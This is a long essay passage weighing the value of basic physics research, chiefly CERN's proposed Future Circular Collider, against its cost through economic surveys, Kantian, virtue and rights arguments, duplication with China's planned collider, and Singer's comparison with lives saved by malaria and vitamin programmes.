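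The feasibility report treats the public's willingness to pay separately because it is a different kind of quantity from the other benefits. Adding it to them would probably also count some benefits twice. More than 80 per cent of survey respondents believed that CERN's research advances understanding of the universe and helps improve the quality of life, so some were presumably offering to pay for the better quality of life. Florio and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the students, who may have been thinking of future applications.

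Reported totals also differ. Gutleber and colleagues gave 110 billion francs for CERN's member states, and 320 billion with associated and observer states. *Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) gives 570 billion. According to the feasibility report, the public would pay 20 times the collider's cost. Even at the discounted cost of 20 billion francs, that is 400 billion, or about 35 francs a year from each of the member states' 380 million adults for 30 years. The median offer was 2 francs a year in France and 20 in Switzerland. A few very generous answers can raise an average far above the median, but it would be unwise to base public spending on them.

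CERN's public brochure *Impact Future Circular Collider* (2026) presents the results with few of these qualifications. It says that the collider has a positive net present value "even under conservative assumptions", and that people see it as worth more than its annual cost to the member states.

### What a price can measure

At best, these surveys show how much people want the knowledge to exist. People who defend its intrinsic value claim instead that the knowledge is good, and could be good even if nobody wanted it. The two are easy to confuse because economists sometimes call the non-use values that such surveys try to measure "intrinsic values", as a textbook quoted by Florio and colleagues notes.

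Catalano and colleagues trace existence value to the pleasure, or utility, of knowing that something may be discovered. Ross deliberately excluded pleasure when he compared his two worlds, so a survey in which people pay for that pleasure measures what he set aside.

Willingness to pay also varies in ways that the value of knowledge presumably doesn't. Understanding the Higgs boson isn't ten times as valuable in Geneva as it is a few kilometres away in France, even if people in Geneva would pay ten times as much for it. Estimates of a discovery's existence value can change when the physics hasn't. They would fall in a recession, because richer people offer more, and might double after a successful television series about particles.

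The answers may not be prices in the ordinary sense. In a study published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. People offered an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They seem to have been expressing approval of saving birds, with little attention to how many. Someone who offers €2 a year for a collider might also offer €2 for a space telescope and €2 for a survey of beetles, but that doesn't mean they would pay €200 a year for a hundred such projects.

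The philosopher Mark Sagoff has argued since the 1980s that surveys of this kind mistake a judgement for a desire. When people think that the country ought to protect a forest, they are giving an opinion about what is right, not reporting a wish that money could satisfy. Others should therefore consider their reasons instead of asking how much they would pay to have their opinion prevail. Some of the protesters fit his description, such as those who thought that only direct beneficiaries should pay for CERN. They were taking a position on fairness, which a price of zero doesn't record.

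Economists have a good practical reason for putting a number on knowledge. A finance ministry has to divide one budget between colliders and hospitals, so it must compare them somehow. If it refuses to put a number on knowledge, its decisions to fund or reject projects will still imply one. A government that pays €1 billion for a telescope, for example, has treated it as worth at least that much. The implied number may then depend on physicists' personal connections to the minister. A survey at least gives the people who will pay a say, and others can check the method. Florio and colleagues say that as science grows more expensive, governments have more to gain from better ways of comparing its costs and benefits.

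The economists are right that governments have to compare, but willingness to pay isn't necessarily the right scale for everything. Courts also have limited budgets, and nobody decides how many trials to hold by asking people what they would pay for justice. A ministry can decide about knowledge as it does about justice, by discussing the reasons for it and then voting on a sum. This is less exact than a survey, but the surveys are less exact than they seem, since their totals range from 110 billion to 570 billion francs.

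Philosophers who reject the economists' figure should also explain what would replace it. Without a replacement, a minister can't tell a collider worth its price from one that costs ten times too much, and even a poor measurement may lead to better decisions than no measurement.

The amount people would pay for knowledge could also be evidence of its value, even if the two aren't the same. If most people, after learning what a collider does, thought it was worth €20 a year of their own money, that would be some reason to believe that the knowledge matters. The evidence would be stronger if they had also heard the arguments and considered the alternatives, which a student who has just read part of a Wikipedia article has had little chance to do.

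*Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* proposes that a project is justified if people would pay more for it than it costs them. This test is too generous because it leaves out the opportunity cost. The same people might prefer to spend the money on a hospital, and several projects could pass when the budget can fund only one.

A better way to use these studies is to leave out existence value. Even someone who sees no intrinsic value in knowledge would accept the remaining benefits, and subtracting them from the cost shows how much the knowledge itself must be worth to justify the spending. For the LHC the gap is €0.3 billion, less than €1 for each adult in the member states, spread over more than thirty years. Many people might think that a fair price for learning that the Higgs boson exists, even if they would never have paid €13.5 billion for it. If GEANT4 is worth half of what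 the economists assumed, the gap grows to €1.7 billion, or between €4 and €5 for each adult.

The net cost of the knowledge from the Future Circular Collider depends mainly on how much its suppliers benefit. If the feasibility report's multipliers are right, the project's practical benefits more than cover its cost, and Europe would get the knowledge free. If the multipliers measure sales rather than benefits, each adult would pay about 12 francs for the knowledge over the life of the project. The delegates who decide in 2028 should find out which is correct before they debate how much the knowledge is worth.

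## Arguments from duty, character and rights

Economists who estimate the value of a collider and utilitarians who compare it with a hospital both judge it by its results. Other defenders of research say that a society should investigate nature because it has a duty to, because good people are curious, or because everyone has a right to take part in science. These arguments don't depend on estimating how much good a discovery will do, so they could support a project whose expected benefits don't justify its cost, but a government would still need to know how much spending they call for.

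### A duty to use one's mind

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), tests a principle by asking whether the person who acts on it could will that everybody did the same, as if by a law of nature. One of his examples is a comfortably off man who would rather enjoy himself than develop a useful talent. Kant admits that a world of such people could exist, but he argues that no rational being could will it, because a rational being necessarily wants to develop all their abilities, which are useful for "all kinds of possible aims".

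Allen Wood, who translated the book, points out that this test can only rule out particular principles and can't show that anyone has a positive duty to develop a talent. In his later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant based the duty on respect for humanity in oneself. He thought that human beings differ from animals because they can choose their own goals, and that respecting this power includes acquiring the abilities needed to reach them.

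A defender of research can try to extend the duty from persons to societies:

1. Everyone has a duty to develop their rational abilities.
2. Understanding nature is one of the highest uses of those abilities.
3. People can do some of this only together, since nobody can build a collider alone.
4. So a society has a duty to investigate nature.

Kant made part of this argument in a 1784 essay, where he wrote that human reason can develop fully only in the species, because one life is too short. *Kant on the History and Development of Practical Reason* (Lenczewska, 2025) connects Kant's account of how reason first emerged with his hopes for its future progress.

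The duty to develop one's own mind is hard to apply to a society, which has no mind of its own. Kant's *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797) names two ends that we have a duty to adopt, our own perfection and other people's happiness. Kant denied that we could have a duty to perfect somebody else, because part of a person's perfection is setting their own goals. A plumber whose taxes go to CERN is developing a physicist's talents rather than her own. The state could reply that it is only giving physicists an opportunity, as it gives children schools. But then it owes the plumber an opportunity too, and it could provide evening classes for much less than a collider costs.

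Kant also calls this a "wide" duty, which requires people to take up an aim but leaves them free to decide how far to pursue it. A society that gave up inquiry altogether would violate it, but a country that left CERN and spent the money on chemistry would not. The philosopher Katja Vogt argues that the duty to cultivate our abilities significantly limits what we owe to others. If so, a Kantian needn't relieve all suffering before doing any physics, but Vogt's argument doesn't determine how much physics to do.

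Kant's example of an idle society was the South Sea Islanders, and he was badly wrong about them. Polynesian navigators crossed thousands of kilometres of open ocean by reading the stars and the swell, and one of them, Tupaia, had joined James Cook's ship in 1769. *Kant's four examples*, an article about this passage, is part of a recent body of work on Kant's writing on race and empire. Anyone who extends the argument to societies could repeat his mistake, because a country without particle physics may be developing its abilities well in other ways.

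### Curiosity as a virtue

In 1983 the philosopher Thomas Hill described a rich man who cut down an old avocado tree and covered his garden with asphalt. The man may have harmed nobody and violated no rights, but his neighbour still wondered what sort of person would do such a thing. We could ask the same about a country that was able to find out what dark matter is and didn't care. On this view, curiosity and love of truth are virtues, settled traits that make people admirable. Good people would want their society to investigate the universe, and a society should act as its members would if they were good.

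Good people are curious, but they are also generous, fair and careful with other people's money, and curiosity is no guide to which virtue should take priority when they conflict. Curiosity is also fairly cheap to satisfy. Someone could spend a lifetime reading about the physics we already have, and not buying a telescope they couldn't afford wouldn't make them incurious.

Aristotle gives more guidance than most philosophers on how much a virtuous person should spend. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes magnificence, the virtue of spending large sums well on things such as temples, warships and choruses for the theatre. The magnificent person spends what suits the object and their own means. Spending too little is petty, and spending too much to show off is vulgar. By this standard, a collider might be suitable for a rich continent but absurd for a poor country.

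But two sensible people could disagree about whether spending €16.2 billion on the Future Circular Collider is magnificent or vulgar, and Aristotle's account offers no way to settle the question except to defer to someone with better judgement. He was also thinking mainly of rich citizens who spent their own money, so the private donors who have pledged €860 million fit his description better than CERN's member states do.

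### A right to share in science

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone has the right to take part in cultural life and to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Unlike the declaration, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is a treaty, and more than 170 states have ratified it. Article 15 of the covenant recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It also requires states to take steps to develop and spread science, to respect researchers' freedom and to recognise the benefits of international cooperation.

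The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), counts scientific knowledge itself as a benefit of science, alongside products such as vaccines and fertilisers. It also treats science as part of cultural life, so everyone has a right to take part in it and in decisions about its direction. It objects to advising poor countries to do only applied science, because this widens the gap in knowledge and power between them and rich countries. The committee's comments are authoritative interpretations of the Covenant, the treaty it monitors, but they don't bind states as the treaty does.

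From these texts a defender of basic research can argue as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to share in scientific knowledge as well as in its applications.
2. Nobody can share in knowledge that nobody has found.
3. Companies won't pay for much of the research that would find it.
4. So states must pay.

The committee accepts much of this. It tells states to put "appropriate resources" for science into their budgets. It also presumes that a state violates the right if it removes programmes necessary for the development of science. If CERN's programme is necessary in this sense, letting it end when the LHC closes in 2041 would need justification.

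But a right to share in what scientists discover is different from a right to any particular discovery. A woman whom a university turns away because of her sex has a complaint against the university, but someone who dies before physicists have explained dark matter has no complaint against anybody, since nobody kept the explanation from them. The committee also lists core obligations, which states must meet as a priority. One is to put public money first into research where people most need progress in "health, food and other basic needs", so a lawyer could use the document more easily against the collider than for it.

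The committee says that the right to science has "an intrinsic value" as well as an instrumental one, but this does not mean that each piece of knowledge has intrinsic value. Similarly, the right to vote may matter in itself, even to people who don't care who wins.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which isn't binding either, asks governments to use research to help build a more humane and just society, "while giving sufficient place to science per se". It also tells them to treat public funding as an investment whose returns are mostly long-term, which is an argument from outcomes. The words "sufficient" and "appropriate" let governments choose almost any level of funding.

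*Right to participate in science* (Xanthaki, 2024), a report by the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, focuses more on who takes part. Its examples include farmers who adapt and improve scientific methods, and people with HIV who help decide what medical researchers should study. A government that wanted to promote this kind of participation would have many better ways to spend €16.2 billion than on a machine that only specialists can operate.

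### Science as culture and as worship

Governments subsidise opera houses and museums without expecting them to make a profit. *Considering the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress* interprets Article 15 as protecting access to culture and science together. If physics is part of a country's culture, as music is, a physicist can fairly ask why funding for physics should have to be justified by spin-offs.

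Unlike the other arguments, this one provides a rough benchmark, which is public spending on culture. Germany's statistical offices put that spending at about €14.5 billion in 2020. The country's contribution to CERN for 2026 is about €270 million, roughly a fiftieth as much. The German research ministry estimates that Germany's share of the new collider would be €4 billion to €5 billion, or about €300 million a year over fifteen years. If particle physics deserves even a small part of what Germany spends on culture, the collider doesn't look extravagant.

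However, most of the culture budget pays for things that people can visit, watch or borrow. Far more people can enjoy a concert than can follow a paper on Higgs boson decay, although many enjoy hearing about the results. Culture ministries also usually try to support many kinds of art. A ministry that spent a large part of its budget on a single opera house for fifteen years would hear complaints even from people who love opera. The comparison with art is therefore a good answer to the charge that physics is useless, but a weaker defence of spending so much on one machine.

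Some scientists have studied nature for a religious reason. The doors of the old Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, which opened in 1874 under James Clerk Maxwell, bear a Latin verse from Psalm 111 that praises the works of the Lord and the people who study them. The argument is that God made the world and saw that it was good, so people honour God by trying to understand it, whether or not they find a use for what they learn.

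An essay from the Henry Center, a Christian institute in the United States, applies this to the Higgs boson. It mentions medical scanners and cancer treatment but argues that Christians should support such research even without them, because truth and knowledge matter. It also argues that increasing human knowledge is a better use of money than a yacht with two helipads, which costs about €135 million. The Future Circular Collider would cost as much as 120 of these yachts, but the comparison is weak because almost any other use of the money would seem better than a yacht. The harder comparison for a Christian is with feeding the hungry, which the essay raises but does not resolve.

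Christians have also disagreed about curiosity. Augustine, writing his *Confessions* around 400, listed it among the temptations. One of his examples was people who investigate nature simply because they want to know, even though the knowledge does them no good. Thomas Aquinas later treated the desire for knowledge as good in moderation but wrong when it distracted people from their duties. A believer who agrees with Aquinas may support a collider but has to ask what it would displace.

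The religious argument also gives no reason to study one part of creation rather than another. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is said to have remarked that the Creator must have an inordinate fondness for beetles. If so, a survey of beetles would honour God at least as well as a collider would.

### An obligation to explore space

In The Planetary Society's *The Moral Case for Space Science* (2025), an interview first recorded in 2020, James Schwartz says that we have a moral obligation to explore space, and above all to study it scientifically. This is a stronger claim than that science is admirable or worth supporting. It implies that a society that could explore space and didn't would be doing wrong, like someone who could easily have helped an injured stranger but walked past.

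The argument in the interview runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientific knowledge and understanding are good in themselves.
2. They also benefit society, and space is an especially good place to look for them, because unfamiliar planets force scientists to revise theories that they developed on Earth.
3. Over the next century or two, science will do more good than mining asteroids or settling Mars.
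4. So science is what we are most strongly obliged to do in space.

The second and third steps are about outcomes. Schwartz asks what we can "most effectively do right now" and answers that science "stands to benefit us the most". The main example is Einstein's question about what it would be like to ride on a beam of light, which eventually led to laser eye surgery. This repeats the argument from unforeseen applications and has the same weaknesses.

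Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society, who conducted the interview, puts more weight on the first step. Dreier rebroadcast the interview in December 2025, after a budget proposal that would have cut NASA's science funding by about half, and said that knowledge would have value even if it led to no spin-offs or economic benefit. But something can be good in itself without anyone being obliged to produce more of it. For example, paintings are good in themselves, but a country does nothing wrong by having fewer painters than it could.

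Schwartz needs a further principle to get from the value of knowledge to an obligation to explore. One candidate is that we must always bring about as much good as we can, which would make the argument a form of ideal utilitarianism. Another is W. D. Ross's view that we have some duty to promote what is good, though other duties may outweigh it. On either principle, the reason to explore is that it produces knowledge, which is good in itself. Schwartz's obligation therefore rests on outcomes, even if nobody ever uses the knowledge.

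Schwartz says more about which activities in space should come first than about how much to spend on science. *The Value of Science in Space Exploration* argues that miners and settlers should stay away from places in space until scientists understand them adequately. This would protect every site of scientific interest, whereas current rules protect only sites that matter in the search for life. The argument is strongest for Mars, where large-scale human activity could make it permanently impossible to find out whether the planet ever had life of its own. But keeping settlers off Mars costs taxpayers very little, so accepting the argument doesn't commit anyone to a larger science budget.

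### A collider that finds nothing new

Suppose the Future Circular Collider runs for decades and every measurement agrees with the Standard Model. This wouldn't prove that building it was a mistake, since a government can only judge a project by what it could reasonably expect when it made the decision. But CERN's member states know this might happen, and they have to decide how much the possibility should count against the project.

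A hedonistic utilitarian, such as Bentham, would look mainly at the collider's by-products, most of which don't depend on a discovery. Without a discovery, the public would miss the excitement and the physicists would be disappointed. But the hedonist should support the collider if its by-products cover the cost, even if it is certain to find nothing new. If they fall far short of the cost, a good chance of a discovery would make little difference, unless the discovery proved useful or delighted an enormous number of people.

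An ideal utilitarian would give the null result some value of its own, because it would let physicists rule out many rival theories. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, which was supposed to carry light, and this became some of the best-known evidence for Einstein's theory of relativity. But that result was valuable because physicists had expected the opposite. If most physicists already expect a measurement to agree with the Standard Model, they will understand little more when it does.

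The ideal utilitarian therefore needs to know how likely a discovery is. Suppose that discovering new physics would be worth 100 units, a null result 10, and the best alternative use of the money 20. If the chance of a discovery is 20 per cent, the collider's expected value is 28 units, and the government should build it. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected value is 14.5 units, and the government shouldn't. Physicists can't say which percentage is closer to the truth.

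Those who defend science spending on grounds of duty or virtue have less reason to worry that the research might find nothing. Kant wrote that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing. A society that searched carefully and honestly reported finding nothing would have used its abilities and shown its love of truth as fully as a luckier one that made a discovery.

The argument from character has limits. People who love the truth want to find it, so they don't keep looking in the same place just for the sake of looking. They also don't exaggerate. If physicists had promised governments an explanation of dark matter while privately expecting none, a defender of virtue should condemn the promise even if the collider then led to an explanation.

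### The same discovery in China

China's plans make duplication a real question for CERN's Future Circular Collider. Chinese physicists proposed the Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC) in September 2012, soon after the discovery of the Higgs boson. It would be a 100-kilometre ring with much the same purpose as CERN's machine. CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025) reported that the physicists completed their technical designs in October 2025. According to Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, the collider is missing from China's current national plan because the Chinese Academy of Sciences preferred a smaller, lower-energy machine (Taipei Times, 2025).

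The Chinese team still plans to build its collider. Gao (2025), in *CEPC Project Status*, describes an engineering phase lasting until 2027, followed by an application to start construction under the national plan for the early 2030s. The team will drop this application if CERN's member states approve CERN's collider first. Lou (2026), in *CEPC规划及与CERN-FCC合作态势*, a presentation to physicists in Guangzhou, says the team intends to contribute to CERN's accelerator and adapt its own detector for use there.

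Lou says the consensus is that the world will build only one of the two machines. The presentation puts the price of the Chinese one at 38 billion yuan (about €5 billion) and the European one at 120 billion yuan. The Chinese figure is the team's own estimate, and construction hasn't started, so the real price could be much higher. Scientific American reported in 2024 that construction would take about a decade. If the government approved the Chinese collider promptly after 2030, it could be running in the 2040s, when CERN hopes to start its own.

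An impartial utilitarian should therefore ask what the European collider would add. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that China would build its machine if Europe didn't, and that either machine would lead to the same discoveries at the same time. Without the European collider, the world's expected spending would be €2.5 billion, for a 50 per cent chance of the knowledge. With it, the world would spend €16.2 billion and be certain of the knowledge. Building the European collider would add €13.7 billion to the expected cost and 50 percentage points to the chance of the knowledge, which is the same rate as paying €27 billion to go from no chance to certainty.

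| Chance that China builds if Europe doesn't | What the added knowledge effectively costs |
|---|---|
| 0% | €16 billion |
| 50% | €27 billion |
| 90% | €117 billion |

A hedonistic utilitarian should be happy to leave the discovery to China if China is likely to build the facility needed for it. People in Europe could enjoy reading about the results just as much, and the training and technology would benefit Chinese workers and firms instead of European ones. Some Chinese people would also gain the pleasure of national pride that some Europeans would lose.

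An ideal utilitarian should usually agree, because a truth about the Higgs boson is worth the same whoever finds it. A second collider could usefully check the first one's results, but two teams using separate detectors at one collider can do much of that checking. Both kinds of utilitarian might want Europe to help pay for the Chinese collider to make it more likely to be built. They should also worry that each side will wait for the other and neither will build anything. China has reduced that danger by saying it will step aside if Europe goes ahead, but Europe has to decide in 2028, before it can know what China will do in 2030.

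A Kantian can't be as content to leave the work to others, because people have to fulfil the duty to develop their abilities themselves. But European physicists could do this by working on the Chinese collider, just as Chinese physicists hope to do at CERN, or by working on another problem. The duty therefore gives Europe a reason to continue doing physics, but not to build a second version of the same collider.

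Love of truth supports the same conclusion, since someone who wants to know the truth would be pleased to learn it from researchers in Beijing. CERN (2026) appeals to the wish to maintain Europe's leadership, which may be a respectable motive but is different from curiosity. The right to science doesn't favour duplication either, since the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says that some fields require a worldwide effort and urges states to cooperate.

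The comparison with art gives the best reason to duplicate research facilities. If Prague closed its orchestra because Vienna has a good one, people in Prague could no longer hear live music regularly near home. Discoveries differ because anybody can read about them once physicists have published them. The comparison works better for what happens around a laboratory, such as teaching, public lectures and visits, and Europe could keep most of that without the largest collider in the world.

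### A discovery that could wait fifty years

Suppose better accelerators would let physicists make the same measurements in fifty years for half the price, or €8.1 billion in today's money. A government earning 3 per cent a year after inflation would need to set aside only about €1.85 billion now to pay for them. Waiting would save about €14.4 billion. Ignoring construction time, the saving is worth about €560 million for each year of delay, or roughly €1.50 a year for every adult in CERN's member states.

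A hedonistic utilitarian should wait unless people would get at least that much enjoyment from having the answers earlier. The median French offer of 2 francs a year doesn't show that building now is better, because the people surveyed were saying what they would pay to support a collider, not how much pleasure they would get from the results. Most adults will probably spend very little time thinking about the mass of the Higgs boson. The hedonist should also count the benefits of training and technology that waiting would delay, and the possibility that the price won't fall. Engineers who know how to build colliders would retire after the LHC closes, and their successors might have to relearn much of it.

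The conclusion an ideal utilitarian should draw depends on why knowledge is good. If it matters only that someone in our species understands the universe, as Thomas Nagel suggested many people believe, a delay of fifty years is trivial. Our species might last another 300,000 years, and fifty is one six-thousandth of that. If each person's own understanding is what matters, as Thomas Hurka mainly holds, the delay is worse, because many people who would have loved to know the answer would die before learning it. They would still be few compared with everyone who could learn it later.

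Either way, an ideal utilitarian should first spend the money on research that can't wait, such as studying the beetles that may die out, recording some languages before their last speakers die, and drilling ice cores before the glaciers melt. Schwartz gives a similar reason for studying Mars before people settle there.

A wide duty to inquire would allow physicists to postpone a collider as long as people went on inquiring into something. A defender of duty might object that people can't put off using their minds indefinitely. Someone who plans to start learning at seventy isn't developing their talents now, and a generation that leaves all its questions to its grandchildren is doing much the same. But physicists who postponed one collider would still have plenty to investigate, including how to build a cheaper one. Lou lists research on accelerating particles with waves in plasma, which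 might eventually make some colliders much smaller.

Arguments from virtue don't settle whether to build the collider now or wait. Curious people would want to know sooner, and would be right to count never finding out as a loss, but they should also be patient and careful with public money. A rich society that could easily afford the collider might reasonably decide not to wait, but one that had to close schools to pay for it should wait.

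## Weighing discovery against urgent needs and other research

CERN's member states could pay for a collider without closing schools, but they could also spend the money in poor countries, where children die of diseases that cost very little to prevent. In its best form, this common objection is a serious argument, though physicists sometimes dismiss it as naive. It doesn't depend on doubting that knowledge is valuable.

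### A child in a pond

By November 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. The philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, asked what people in rich countries owed them. He imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though he will muddy his clothes. He offers a principle that explains why, in two strengths:

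- **Strong:** if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
- **Weak:** if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

Neither version depends on how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. Singer also applied the principle to governments. Britain had given the refugees £14.75 million and expected to spend about thirty times as much, £440 million, on developing the supersonic airliner Concorde.

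Applied to a collider, the argument runs as follows:

1. Deaths from malaria and malnutrition are very bad.
2. Governments could prevent many of them with the money for a collider.
3. Giving up the collider would not sacrifice anything of comparable moral importance.
4. So governments ought to give it up and prevent the deaths.

A defender of the collider can accept the principle and dispute the third step. Singer doesn't assume that only suffering matters, since his definition of a sacrifice includes failing to promote "some moral good, comparable in significance" to the harm. The weak version may not apply to a collider, because giving up an understanding of dark matter sacrifices something morally significant if that understanding has more than the tiny value Wrenn would allow a truth. The strong version is harder to answer, because the defender must show that the knowledge matters about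 as much as the lives.

Philippe Verdoux objected to the LHC in a 2010 essay for the IEET, a think tank concerned with ethics and new technology. The physicist Brian Cox had written that the world "would be truly impoverished" without the knowledge that such projects have given us. Verdoux replied that much of the world is literally impoverished, and that nearly 16,000 children were dying every day of avoidable hunger-related illnesses. He argued that the LHC's defenders would agree that material needs should come first if they suddenly found themselves destitute.

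Destitute people would probably put their own meals before scientific discovery. They would also put them before the education of other people's children, and we don't conclude that nobody should pay for schools. Imagining ourselves in their place helps us appreciate their need, but it doesn't determine how much of a budget should go to meeting it.

The astronomer Martin Rees argued that we don't have to choose between understanding the universe and solving global problems, because each helps the other. Verdoux, who worried even more about catastrophes that could end civilisation than about hunger, replied that making some effort against these dangers is different from making every effort. Verdoux is right about the money, since a euro spent on research can't also be spent on preventing catastrophes. Verdoux's proposal to shut the LHC temporarily was weaker, because CERN had already built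 the machine and would have saved only the running costs. CERN has not yet started building the Future Circular Collider, so its member states could still save nearly all the money.

### How many lives

GiveWell, an American organisation, looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates what it cost to save a life through four programmes that it supported from 2022 to 2024. The figures are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to have their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. The collider's €16.2 billion is about $19 billion, so the arithmetic is:

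$19 billion ÷ $5,500 ≈ 3.5 million lives

$19 billion ÷ $3,500 ≈ 5.4 million lives

The lower figure is roughly the population of Uruguay. *The great high-energy write-off* (Robinson, 2015) puts the LHC's cost at more than $10 billion, for which the same method gives at least 1.8 million.

Nobody could save so many people at these prices. Figures in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) imply that it directed about $427 million in 2025. Spread over fifteen years, the collider money would come to nearly $1.3 billion a year, three times as much. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so to save 3.5 million lives from malaria alone, charities would have to prevent more than a third of the deaths it causes in that time. They would soon run out of villages without nets and have to pay for harder work that saves fewer lives per dollar.

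| Average cost of saving a life | Lives that $19 billion would save |
|---|---|
| $5,500 | 3.5 million |
| $20,000 | 950,000 |
| $50,000 | 380,000 |

Even if saving a life cost nine times what GiveWell pays to save one with bed nets, the money needed to build the collider would save 380,000 people. Including the cost of running the collider would raise this number, and subtracting its practical benefits would lower it.

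The private donors who have pledged €860 million (about $1 billion) are in a more awkward position than the governments, because they need nobody's permission to give the money to a different cause. By GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life, that money could save between 180,000 and 290,000 people.

Some opponents of CERN's proposed collider would put the climate first. Noé21's *CERN Must Abandon Its Mega-Collider Project* (2025), a report by a Swiss environmental group, estimates that building the tunnel would release 1.2 to 2.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If each tonne does €200 of damage, the total is €240 million to €540 million, at most about 3 per cent of the construction cost. These emissions matter much less than what else governments could do with the money.

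### Whether the money would reach the poor

In 1970 Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun in Zambia, wrote to Ernst Stuhlinger, the associate director for science at a NASA centre, to ask how he could propose spending billions on a voyage to Mars while children were starving. Stuhlinger replied in *Why Explore Space?* (1970) with a "supposedly true" story about a German count who lived some 400 years earlier. The count gave much of his income to the poor, but he also supported a man who ground lenses, and his plague-stricken townspeople complained that he was paying for a useless hobby. The lens grinder's work, along with that of others, led to the microscope, which in Stuhlinger's view relieved far more suffering than giving the money to the poor could have.

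Stuhlinger's story of a count who funded lens-making during a plague leaves out the patrons whose spending produced nothing useful, such as those who paid for alchemy. The townspeople's objection to the count was also reasonable, because scientists didn't identify the bacterium that causes plague until 1894, much too late to help them. Satellites were a better example. Stuhlinger expected them to help farmers by surveying crops and soil, and they now do, but governments can launch them without funding a crewed mission to Mars.

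Stuhlinger's most interesting argument was that giving up on Mars would not feed hungry children, though he said he would gladly pay more tax to feed them. Congress approves money for particular purposes, and if it refused NASA's request, he said, the funds "would simply not be levied from the taxpayer" unless another department had won an increase.

Congress put this prediction to the test in October 1993, when it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a 54-mile ring under construction in Texas. Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) reported that the estimated price had risen from $4.4 billion to at least $11 billion. The federal government and Texas had already spent about $2 billion. The American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993) lists the budget deficit among the main reasons for the cancellation. It quotes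 Sherwood Boehlert, a leading opponent, who called the SSC good science but not "affordable science". According to Kevles, in *Good-bye to the SSC*, some opponents did have the poor in mind, and objected to paying for a collider while Congress was cutting programmes for nutrition, vaccination and education.

Cancelling the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) freed no money for other research in the first year, because the $640 million that would have paid for construction went on closing the project down, according to AIP's *It's Over* (1993). For the following year, President Clinton requested $460 million less for the SSC and $502 million less for the Energy Department as a whole. The department's other science programmes would have gained about $7 million in total, less than 2 per cent of the SSC saving, based on figures in AIP's *Department of Energy FY95 Budget Request* (1994).

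The SSC's cancellation did not lead to more aid for the world's poor either. The Congressional Research Service's *International Affairs Budget Trends, FY1980-FY2000* shows that American development aid, in 2000 prices, rose from $8.0 billion in 1993 to $8.6 billion in 1994. But the SSC's money was paying for its closure that year, and the increase in aid went mainly to new programmes in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Congress cut development aid by 22 per cent in 1996. Total foreign aid, including military aid, fell from $14.3 billion in 1993 to $11.8 billion in 1997.

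Stuhlinger's prediction was therefore right about the SSC. This is only one case, and Congress was unusually eager to reduce the deficit. But Britain decided in 2025 to cut its aid budget to spend more on defence, so there is little reason to think it would use money saved on CERN to buy mosquito nets.

This is a good answer to give a physicist who wonders whether to resign, or a voter who wonders whether to campaign against the collider, because neither decides where the savings would go. A government does decide, so it can't justify the collider by saying that it would otherwise have spent the money on something worse.

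Steven Weinberg proposed raising taxes and increasing public spending, according to Physics Today's *Steven Weinberg in the New York Review of Books* (2012). That might pay for both the collider and the nets. But a larger budget also runs out, and if there are still children to save when it does, the government faces the same choice.

### The opera house

Defenders of science also say that the objection would rule out too much. If it is wrong for governments to build colliders while children die of malaria, it is also wrong for them to pay for opera or for much of what universities do, and wrong for anyone to buy a coat just because it looks good.

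In the case of the coat, Singer thinks we ought to give the money away and that it is wrong not to. He also points out that Australia's aid to the refugees came to less than a twelfth of the cost of the Sydney Opera House. When critics call his conclusion too drastic, he answers that how people usually judge has no bearing on whether it is true, and that his critics need to find a mistake in the principle or the argument.

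So the reply doesn't refute Singer, but it is a problem for anyone who objects only to the collider. Germany alone spends nearly as much on culture every year as the collider would cost to build. Anyone who wants to spend physics money on mosquito nets should explain why they wouldn't cut theatre funding first. A follower of Singer would have a stronger reason to keep funding universities, because they train doctors.

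Many people are more certain that spending money on opera is permissible than of any philosophical principle, and they may reasonably reject Singer's principle for that reason. But they still think a passerby must save a child drowning in a pond, so they need a different account of what we owe to strangers.

### What each theory would pay

A hedonistic utilitarian compares the pleasure each use of the money would produce. A child saved from malaria might live for another 60 years and be awake for about 350,000 hours. If those hours are pleasant on the whole, saving 3.5 million lives would add about 1.2 trillion pleasant hours. To get as much pleasure from the collider's results, everyone on Earth would have to spend about 150 enjoyable hours on them. If saving a life costs $50,000, the figure falls to 16 hours, which is still more time than most people will want to spend on the results.

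The collider's practical benefits might cover its cost, but they would go mainly to firms and workers in rich countries, where an extra euro adds much less to welfare than it does in rural Nigeria. The hedonist should therefore choose the nets if they are the alternative. If the government would otherwise spend the money on tanks, the hedonist may well prefer the collider.

An ideal utilitarian needs an exchange rate between knowledge and lives. Let K be the value of the knowledge, L the value of saving one life, and N the number of lives that the money would save. Ignoring the collider's other benefits, it is the better choice only if:

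K / L > N

The left side is the number of lives the knowledge is worth. It has to be more than 380,000, even on the most expensive assumption in the table.

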